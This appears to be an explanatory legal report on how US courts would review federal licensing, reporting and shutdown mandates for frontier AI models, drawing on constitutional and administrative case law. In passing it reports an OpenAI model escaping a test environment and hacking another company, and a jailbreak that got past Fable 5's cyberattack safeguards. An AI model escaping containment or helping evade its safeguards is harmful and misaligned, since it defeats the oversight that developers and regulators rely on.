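# How US Courts Would Review Federal Licensing and Reporting Rules for Advanced AI

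## What the mandates are and how a court tests them

Advanced AI models are general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, whose training takes enormous computing power. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed requiring the companies that build them to report to the government, get its permission before releasing a model, or switch a model off when an official orders it. A company can challenge such a rule in court, and judges may refuse to enforce a statute or agency order that conflicts with the Constitution, a power known as judicial review. Most such suits start in a federal district court, and appeals go to one of thirteen courts of appeals. The Supreme Court hears a case only if the justices choose to.

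No general federal licensing or reporting rule for AI is in force, so no court has reviewed one. Predictions about how a court would rule therefore rest on cases about other industries and other kinds of speech.

### Four model mandates

Because the proposals in Congress change with each draft, this report uses four short invented rules that cover the main types. All four apply to AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same compute threshold as in the most detailed House bill.

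- Confidential report: A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations shall give the Secretary of Commerce its safety test results, a description of the training run and prompt notice of any serious safety incident. The Secretary shall keep this information confidential.
- Published report: Before a developer releases a model above the threshold, it shall post on its website its plan for preventing catastrophic harm and the results of its safety tests. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken security.
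- License: No developer shall train a model above the threshold, or release one, until the Secretary has licensed that step. The Secretary shall grant the license if the developer shows that the step poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.
- Shutdown order: The Secretary may order a developer to withdraw a model above the threshold that is already in use, on finding that the model poses an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. The developer shall comply within 24 hours.

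The texts deliberately leave out details. None of them defines catastrophic harm, the license sets no deadline for the Secretary's answer, and a developer under a shutdown order gets no hearing. The license also combines two permissions that a court might treat differently, one for training a model on a company's own computers and one for offering it to the public.

### Federal law in December 2026

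Congress has not passed a general statute requiring AI developers to report to the government or obtain a license. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Several bills and drafts are pending.

The most detailed is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the US House in July. It contains versions of three of the four mandates. Any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have 72 hours to tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce about a critical safety incident, such as losing control of the model or the theft of its weights (the numbers learned in training that, with the model's architecture, make up a working model). Every three months, large developers (those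 with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years) would also have to submit a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

The publication duties are broader. Large developers would have to post a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Every covered developer would have to post a report on each new model by the day it deploys the model, including its risk assessments and their results. Developers could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material but would have to give the Under Secretary the unredacted version.

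A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a covered model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. This is probably a registration requirement rather than a license, because the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the provision gives the Under Secretary no ground for rejecting it. The licenses that the Under Secretary would grant or refuse are for private auditors, whom the largest developers would have to hire.

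The bill's emergency power goes further than the model shutdown order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development and internal use, as well as its deployment, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million per day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

H.R. 9925 has not advanced beyond its July 23 referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's bill tracker entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill turns one part of a longer proposal into legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The longer proposal, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft dated June 2. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk frameworks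 and would make them liable for up to $1 million per day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also preempt, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The preemption in H.R. 9925 is narrower but has no end date. Its sponsors say in the US House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that it targets frontier-safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois.

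A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals only with shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, days after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. The bill would require developers to build in a way to shut a model down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The sponsors left the central questions of which companies, models and incidents the bill would cover to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a branch of the department.

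The Senate has come closer to a license. Negotiators have discussed requiring developers to design against catastrophic risks and letting the government block the release of models that officials judge unsafe (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Reuters). A company could contest a block in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators were still deciding how far the power would reach and had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The reporting doesn't show whether the senators intend to make companies wait for approval or to make the government act to stop a release, and the difference matters a good deal. The talks had stalled by September 29. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any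 committee vote would have to come in the lame-duck session after the November election.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants tests at the national laboratories and has since released a separate framework for catastrophic risks, covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

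The president has so far preferred cooperation. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2, 2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners.

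Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause gives developers limited protection. It governs only how officials read section 3, so it does not remove any power an agency has under another law, and it cannot bind Congress. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer would need to rely on a statute or the Constitution to challenge a compulsory scheme.

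### Getting a case before a judge

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to live disputes, so a plaintiff must have standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), that requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A developer above the compute threshold could easily show such an injury, and it could sue before breaking the law. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court let a group sue in advance because it planned to speak in a way that a statute arguably prohibited and faced a credible threat of enforcement. A company well below the threshold would probably lack standing. It is less clear whether users who lose access to a model could sue, because in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Court rejected a broad "right to listen" and required a specific connection between listener and speaker. A voluntary review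 would give anyone little basis to sue.

A case must also be ripe, meaning that the dispute is developed enough for a judge to decide. The leading example is *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), in which drug companies challenged a labeling rule before the government had enforced it. The Court heard the case because the question was purely legal and the companies had to choose immediately between costly compliance and the risk of penalties. A developer facing a reporting deadline is in the same position. A suit challenging the Kill Switch Act on the day it passes might fail because the agency would not yet have decided whom the law covers.

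A case becomes moot when the dispute ends before the court can rule. This can happen quickly. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 and lifted them within the month. Courts can still decide some of these cases under two exceptions. First, if an agency voluntarily drops a measure, it must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume it, as the Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Second, courts may decide a dispute that ends too soon to be fully litigated if the same party can reasonably expect to face it again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Court held that even two years was too short. A shutdown order lasting weeks would easily be short enough, but the developer would still have to show that it could reasonably expect another one.

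Congress can also affect when courts review an order, as H.R. 9925 would. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without notice if the danger is too imminent to give it. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing within the department, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days unless a final order replaced it. A final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed. Until the Secretary issued one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A model could thus be offline for six weeks before a judge reviewed the evidence, and if the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no judge would review it at all. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could set aside a final order if it was "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful.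 Under this standard, judges check that the official weighed the evidence and gave reasons, without deciding the matter afresh.

Most developers would not want to wait for a full trial, so they would ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while the case goes on. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it and that an injunction serves the public interest. The plaintiffs in *Winter* were environmental groups that wanted limits on the Navy's sonar training to protect whales. The Court ruled for the Navy, holding that the need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the whales, and government lawyers would surely cite the case to defend a shutdown order. In speech cases, the likelihood of success tends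 to decide the matter, because courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm. An injunction won by one developer may not protect others. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), district courts may generally issue injunctions no broader than the plaintiffs need, although the Court left open whether judges can still set aside an agency's rule for everyone.

A plaintiff can challenge a law in all or most of its applications (a facial challenge) or only in its application to the plaintiff (an as-applied challenge). If the Secretary refused a university laboratory a license to release a model for research, the laboratory could argue that requiring a release license is never lawful, or only that this refusal was unlawful. The first argument would bring broader relief but is harder to win. Under *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the challenger must ordinarily show that the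 law would be invalid in every circumstance, though speech cases follow a separate test that is still demanding.

The distinction could decide whether a court hears a case under H.R. 9925. The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers a claim that the emergency section, or the Secretary's "structure or authority", violates the Constitution. A facial challenge plainly fits that exception, but a claim that one provisional order violates one developer's rights fits less clearly. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) would help the developer, because the Court required a clear statement from Congress before reading a statute to bar judicial review of constitutional claims. The government could respond that the bill usually postpones such a claim rather than barring it.

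### Levels of scrutiny

Once a case about individual rights reaches the merits, the judge chooses a level of scrutiny, which determines how strong the government's reasons must be and which side has the burden of proof.

Rational-basis review is the most lenient test. A court upholds the rule if any legitimate reason could support it. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices conceded that the requirement might often be needless and wasteful, but it was enough that legislators might have thought it useful for eye health. The state did not have to prove that they were right.

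Under intermediate scrutiny, the rule must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than needed. New York City required bands playing at a bandshell in Central Park to use the city's own sound equipment and technician. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) because it controlled noise regardless of the music played, and the city did not have to find the least restrictive means.

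Strict scrutiny requires a rule to serve a compelling interest by the narrowest means. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, allowed large political signs but limited signs giving directions to a church service to six square feet and a few hours of display. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court struck down the rules because they treated signs differently based on their content, and the town could not explain why directional signs threatened its appearance or traffic safety more than other signs did.

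The level of scrutiny a court chooses often settles the outcome. Courts applied all three levels to a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. The court of appeals applied rational-basis review and let it take effect. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. Lawyers for an AI developer would likewise spend much of their effort arguing over which level applies, because a requirement to publish a report is easy to defend as ordinary business regulation and much harder to defend if a court sees the government dictating a company's opinions. Some laws do survive strict scrutiny. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court applied it and upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money.

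These levels apply to claims about rights. A developer can also argue that Congress had no power to pass the law, and courts use different tests for that argument.

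## Whether Congress may regulate AI development at all

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. None of them mentions technology or public safety, so a federal AI law would rest mainly on the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. The Necessary and Proper Clause also lets Congress pass laws that help carry out the listed powers. A rule that falls outside these powers is invalid, however strong the government's reasons for it.

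A challenge on this ground would probably fail for all four model mandates if the developer sells its models, but it would be stronger if the developer sells nothing.

### Four Supreme Court cases

From 1937 until *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court rejected nearly every claim that Congress had exceeded its commerce power. In *Lopez*, a San Antonio high school student had brought a handgun to school, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against having a gun in or near a school. The Court held that Congress may regulate three things: the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways; its instrumentalities and the people and things moving in it, such as trucks and their cargo; and activities that substantially affect it. Only the last could cover a gun in a school. The government argued that school violence raises insurance costs and harms education, which makes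 workers less productive. Five justices rejected this argument because it would let Congress regulate anything, and they struck down the law.

In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), a Virginia Tech student sued two football players she said had raped her, under a federal law that let victims of gender-motivated violence seek damages. This time Congress had compiled long findings on how such violence keeps people from traveling and working, but the Court still struck down the provision. It refused to add up the national effects of noneconomic violent crimes, and it noted that it had upheld regulation of activity within a single state only where the activity was economic.

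In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), by contrast, the Court upheld the federal cannabis ban as applied to two California patients who used home-grown cannabis lawfully under state law. It relied on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), in which a farmer had exceeded his federal wheat quota to feed his own farm. Neither crop was for sale, but a farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy it, and if many farmers do the same, national demand falls. The *Raich* Court defined economic activity as producing, distributing and consuming commodities, and added that exempting home growers would undermine the general ban. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which he read as allowing Congress to regulate even noneconomic local activity if its regulation of a wider market would otherwise fail.

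*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned the requirement in the 2010 health care law that most people have health insurance. Chief Justice Roberts and the four dissenters agreed that the commerce power did not authorize the requirement, because people without insurance were doing nothing in that market and Congress may not use the power to order people into commerce. The Court upheld the requirement only because a different majority treated the penalty for ignoring it as a tax.

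### A lab, a university and a hobbyist

A commercial lab buys chips and electricity and sells access to its models in every state. *Lopez* and *Morrison* would not help it challenge federal regulation, because those cases limited Congress's power over noneconomic activity. If the lab trained a model only for its own staff, the government would cite *Wickard*, which upheld federal limits on wheat a farmer grew for his own use. It would argue that a company that builds its own tool also affects interstate demand, because it doesn't buy one.

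A university has a better argument. It could say that research and teaching aren't commerce, and cite the *Lopez* majority's warning that the government's theory would allow federal control of school curricula. But in *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), a case about a nonprofit summer camp, the Court saw no reason to treat nonprofits differently under the Commerce Clause. A model that a physics department trains for itself also probably replaces one it would have rented, so the training could still affect the market.

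The government would also argue that no one can reach the threshold of 10^26 operations without spending heavily in a national market. An H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI training, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so reaching the threshold takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips would lower that cost, but it would still be large. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the gun in *Lopez* had also been bought, and the Court still held that the commerce power did not let Congress ban possessing it in a school zone.

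A hobbyist couldn't afford to train a model above the threshold. More realistically, someone would download such a model, retrain it slightly and post the new weights for free. (The text of the model license leaves unclear whether it covers that person.) Even without a sale, posting the weights sends them across state lines, and in *United States v. Hornaday* (2004) the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia called the internet an instrumentality of interstate commerce.

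If the hobbyist kept the weights on a home computer, the government would have to rely on *Raich*. It would argue that licensing dangerous models would accomplish little if anyone may keep and alter an unlicensed copy. A judge might find that tinkering with a model for fun is further from producing a commodity than growing cannabis. This is the challenger's strongest case of the three, though a court that followed *Raich* would probably still rule for the government.

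*NFIB* helps none of them, because each has chosen to train or release a model.

### The search for a limiting principle

Judges ask for a limiting principle because listing Congress's powers means little if one of them covers everything. They test the government's argument by asking what else it would let Congress do. In *NFIB*, Justice Scalia asked whether a Congress that could make people buy insurance could also make them buy broccoli. A judge reviewing an AI licensing rule might ask whether Congress could also require licenses for spreadsheet software.

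The government's safest argument is that it regulates only economic activity. *Lopez* and *Morrison* already draw this line, which leaves most violent crime and family life to the states. The argument would not reassure a judge who worried that Congress could also license commercial spreadsheet software. Congress probably could, because the Commerce Clause doesn't limit how strictly it may regulate an activity that is economic and affects interstate commerce. Any protection against such a rule would have to come from other law, above all the First Amendment.

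The scale of computing is easier to measure but weaker as a constitutional principle. The size of a training run helps show that its effect on commerce is substantial, but not that the activity is economic. A ban on having only very expensive guns near schools would still have regulated gun possession. Congress could also lower the threshold at any time, and a threshold of 10^20 operations would cover a training run that a good home graphics card could finish in a few weeks.

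Congress could instead write the limit into the statute with a jurisdictional element, a clause that makes the government prove a link to interstate commerce in each case. After *Lopez*, Congress amended the school gun law to cover only guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it, and the courts of appeals have upheld the new version. None of the four model mandates has such a clause. Adding one would give a mandate good protection against a facial challenge. It would exclude very few developers, because nearly every AI chip crosses a state or national border and the government could almost always prove the link easily.

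The distinction between regulating activity and compelling it matters more. A reporting rule compels action, but only from someone who has trained a model, and a shutdown order makes a developer stop doing something. The AI Kill Switch Act requires developers to build in a means of shutdown, which is a condition on making a product, like a rule that cars must have seat belts.

A duty on people who merely own computers would be harder to defend. President Biden's 2023 order sought reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained anything on it. Buying a cluster is plainly economic, but a statute that covered possession alone would look more like the law in *Lopez*, and the owner of an idle cluster could also cite *NFIB*.

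### The Corporate Transparency Act in court

The closest recent test of a federal reporting requirement involved company ownership. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies to give the Treasury the names, birth dates, addresses and identity document numbers of the people who owned or controlled them. Congress wanted to stop criminals from hiding money in anonymous shell companies. The Treasury estimated that the Act covered 32.6 million existing companies. Willful violators faced up to two years in prison.

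In *National Small Business United v. Yellen*, a small-business association and one of its members, Isaac Winkles, challenged the Corporate Transparency Act in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Judge Liles Burke ruled for them on March 1, 2024. The Act applied to a company because someone had filed papers with a state to create it, and the government had conceded that filing papers doesn't by itself bring the Commerce Clause into play. The government relied instead on what companies do afterward. Burke agreed that many companies engage in commerce, but replied that Congress can't regulate a whole class because some members do, or regulate people now because they will predictably trade later. He wrote that the commerce power would be "functionally limitless" if so loose a connection were enough.

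The government also argued that the Act was an essential part of its wider regulation of financial crime, the argument that had worked in *Raich*. Burke found that it wasn't essential, because a 2016 rule already made banks collect nearly the same information from their corporate customers. He also rejected the government's national security and foreign affairs arguments, reasoning that creating companies is an internal matter that the states have always handled. Officials defending an AI law would surely cite national security, but this part of the ruling suggests that relying on it alone would be risky for a purely domestic rule.

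Burke also explained that Congress could validly have required the same disclosures from companies as soon as they engaged in commerce, or banned the use of interstate commerce to launder money. He counted telecommunications networks among the channels of commerce, so a duty that began when a developer offered a model online would probably have satisfied him. A duty that began with training would be a little less secure under his reasoning, because a challenger could argue that the sale is still in the future. The government would answer that making a product is already economic activity.

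The government appealed to the Eleventh Circuit and won. In *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Brasher (2025) wrote for a unanimous panel on December 16, 2025, and read the same text differently. He reasoned that the filing of papers only identified which companies had to report, while the Act regulated how they operated afterward and in effect prohibited anonymous business dealings. He called business companies commercial by their very nature and noted that the Act exempted nonprofits and many inactive firms. The plaintiffs' own evidence weakened their case because it showed that Winkles's two companies had annual sales of about $8 million and $5 million. Neither plaintiff had identified a covered company that did no business.

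The remaining question was whether the regulated activity substantially affects interstate commerce, and courts ask only whether Congress had a rational basis for concluding that it does. Congress had held hearings and made findings about shell companies and fraud, and the panel deferred to those findings. A similar record would help an AI bill, although *Morrison* shows that findings can't sustain a law that regulates noneconomic activity.

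Brasher did recognize limits. Ordinary criminal laws, such as those in *Lopez* and *Morrison*, still fail the test. A law that regulates economic activity on its face doesn't need a jurisdictional element, but other laws ordinarily do. The panel accepted that Congress can't compel people to enter commerce, but found that this Act didn't, because it covered companies already active in commerce. The plaintiffs had also described hypothetical companies that operated within one state. Brasher left those to as-applied challenges and cited *Raich* as an example, though the challengers in that case lost.

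The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and West Virginia and 24 other states supported them. The states objected that the ruling let Congress regulate every state-chartered company, according to Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up*. A second group of plaintiffs filed its own petition. Its suit had led to an injunction in Texas, which the Supreme Court paused in January 2025.

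By then the Treasury had largely abandoned the Act. *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026) announced a final rule exempting all American companies. Government lawyers then told the Supreme Court that the case was probably moot. Sauer, McArthur and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* that only about 28,000 foreign companies would have to report in the first year. They defended the Act as a regulation of foreign commerce, over which Congress has broader power, but did not defend its application to domestic companies. They also accepted that Congress can't regulate inactivity under its power over interstate commerce.

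The Court refused both petitions on October 5, 2026, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). The refusal did not decide which side was right. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and as of August no other court of appeals had decided the question. A developer suing in California or Washington, D.C., could still ask a judge to follow Burke.

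### Whether a duty to report regulates commerce

The challengers' basic objection was that giving information to the government isn't commerce. The Texas group's petition, by the Center for Individual Rights (2026), complained of a mandate on companies "merely because they exist". NFIB (2024), the small-business federation that had also brought the insurance case, argued in a brief to the Eleventh Circuit that an activity is economic only if it introduces, produces or exchanges goods or services. Telling the Treasury who owns a company does none of these. The judge in Texas had similarly written, in a passage quoted in the Liberty Justice Center's *Texas Top Cop Shop SCOTUS Amicus Brief*, that Congress doesn't have power over everything about a company just because it is a company.

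The government replies that requiring a report is a way of regulating the report's subject. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Is Constitutional, Feds Maintain* (2025) reports that the Justice Department told another appeals court that the Act regulated businesses to prevent certain anonymous transactions. Sauer and colleagues cited *Electric Bond & Share v. SEC* (1938), in which the Supreme Court called the submission of information a familiar kind of regulation and asked whether it concerned activities within Congress's power. The government's argument seems right, because otherwise Congress could punish securities fraud but could not make a company file its accounts.

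The reply works better for AI than it did for company ownership, where the government had to argue that entities with a corporate charter also do business. Only a developer that has trained a very large model must file the confidential report, and that training meets even *NFIB*'s narrow definition if the developer means to sell the model or access to it. The quarterly reports in H.R. 9925 are safer still, because they apply only to developers that already have large revenues. The published report and the release license apply when a developer offers a model to others, and the shutdown order applies to a model already in use. A developer would need a training license just to produce a model, so the government would have to rely on *Wickard* and *Raich* to require one from a developer that never plans to sell or share its model.

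## Whether existing statutes let the executive act alone

Congress could probably enact all four mandates, at least for companies that sell their models, but has enacted none. Two administrations have turned to older laws instead. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to order developers to report to the government. In June 2026 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls in a way that took two Anthropic models offline for everyone.

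An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, and the president has few powers of his own over private business in the United States. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. A developer challenging an AI licensing or reporting rule would therefore start with the text of the statute cited as authority for it.

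### How courts read an agency's statute

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice called Chevron deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing companies challenged a rule making herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry. The Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how agencies act and how courts review them. That law requires judges to decide all questions of law, so they must now find the best reading of a statute themselves.

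Judges may still consult the agency's view. It carries the most weight if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. Congress can also leave part of a decision to the agency by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The model license does this, because the Secretary must decide whether a training run or release poses an "unreasonable risk". A court would give the Secretary some room on how much risk is unreasonable, but it would decide for itself what counts as a release. (How much choice Congress may hand over at all is a constitutional question, which courts answer with the intelligible principle test.)

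### The major questions doctrine

An agency that claims a power of vast economic or political weight needs clear authority from Congress, which means more than a plausible reading of a vague phrase. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had authority to set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", and it read those words to cover shifting the country's electricity from coal to cleaner sources. The Court found the phrase too vague for so large a power, and noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar program. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court held that a statute letting the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student-aid rules in an emergency did not let him cancel $430 billion in student debt.

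In the most recent case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports during a national emergency, and President Trump had used it to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. They pointed out that no previous president had imposed tariffs under IEEPA in its half century of existence, and that the government itself valued the trade deals at stake at up to $15 trillion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by reading the text in the ordinary way. A challenger may therefore win without the doctrine if the government's reading of a statute is not the best one.

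### Whether the doctrine covers national security

Government lawyers would describe almost any order about advanced AI as a matter of national security, and the justices disagree about whether the major questions doctrine applies there. Justice Kavanaugh argued that it does not in a concurrence to *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about telephone and internet subsidies that the Supreme Court (2025) decided on other grounds. In his view, the doctrine is an assumption about what Congress usually intends. He reasoned that Congress usually keeps major domestic decisions for itself, but usually wants the president to have flexibility on security and foreign policy and states any limits it wants there. The president also has some constitutional power in those areas. Kavanaugh listed broad grants of power from the country's first years, including a 1794 law that let the president impose embargoes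 whenever he thought public safety required them.

He repeated the argument in his *Learning Resources* dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, and added that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) agreed with him. Roberts rejected any exception for emergencies, but he rejected one for foreign affairs only for tariffs. The Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, he wrote, so there is no reason to presume that Congress gave it away in vague language. He did not decide whether the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign affairs. Three justices favor a foreign affairs exception, three refused it for tariffs, and the other three did not need to decide.

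Export controls lie somewhere in between. Like the tariff power, the power to regulate foreign commerce belongs to Congress, so a challenger could extend Roberts's reasoning to export controls. Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only to the extent that the president has independent powers. The government would reply that Congress has let presidents restrict exports since the 1790s, and would cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), which upheld a presidential ban on selling arms to Bolivia and Paraguay while they were at war. Gorsuch called that a narrow precedent because the statute covered one class of goods and two countries and required the president to make a finding first. The government probably has the better argument when it stops a product from leaving the country, but its argument is weaker when an order mostly affects people inside the United States.

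### The 2023 reporting order

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information and reports needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce officials have used it for decades to send mandatory surveys to manufacturers. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the same power to make AI developers report on an ongoing basis about their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough connections between its machines.

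The administration said in January 2024 that it had begun to compel reports. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, a company would notify the department if it had carried out a covered training run or acquired a covered cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

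Republican lawmakers and industry groups objected that Congress had passed the Act to ensure the military could get steel, weapons and other supplies. On this view, the government is studying industrial capacity when it surveys how many engines a factory can build, but it is starting to regulate a product when it imposes a standing duty to hand over a chatbot's safety tests. A challenger would add that the Act was more than seventy years old and that no president had used it to supervise a new technology. This resembles the objection to the IEEPA tariffs, where the novelty of the government's claim counted against it.

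The government's position was stronger than this suggests. Section 705 plainly authorizes mandatory reports, so officials did not have to infer the power from a vague phrase, as they did with "waive or modify". The Act also defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and a government that may buy AI for military use has reason to ask whether the models are reliable and the weights secure. Most importantly, a reporting requirement leaves companies free to train and release what they like. A court would find it hard to treat reports from 15 companies as a major question when the earlier cases involved hundreds of billions of dollars or the whole electricity supply. The weakest part was probably the request for red-team results on dangers with little connection to defense production, and a court could have struck down that part alone.

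No court ruled on any of this before President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and the department never completed the rule. As long as Congress keeps section 705 in force, another president could try again, and a requirement to report confidentially on defense-related capabilities would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. The published report would not have a good chance, because section 705 protects confidential information that companies hand over and does not let the government make them publish anything.

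### The letter of June 12, 2026

The Commerce Department can privately tell one company that it now needs a license for certain exports, using what officials call an is-informed letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers.

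Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was much broader. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, while its sister model, Mythos 5, was available only to selected organizations. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access to it, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, as the company recounted in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models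 for everyone that evening. (Whether the government owed the company a hearing first is a question of due process.)

The immediate cause was a reported jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Officials considered it very serious. Anthropic replied that it had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second, section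 744.22(b) of the department's regulations, lets it require a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

On the government's best reading, the two provisions cover this kind of danger. A model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them would be useful to any spy agency, and Mayer Brown, a law firm otherwise skeptical of the letter, agreed that there was public evidence of the risk. The worldwide scope also makes sense on this reading. A ban limited to a few countries might achieve little, because a Chinese agency can use an account in a third country or hide its location.

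Critics respond that the risk of spying by a few countries cannot justify a license requirement for every foreigner. The letter shut out Canadian programmers and Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. The regulation's wording supports this objection because it refers to specific exports and particular end users. A court might accept that some countries beyond the list are likely routes for diversion, but it would probably want a reason for including every country.

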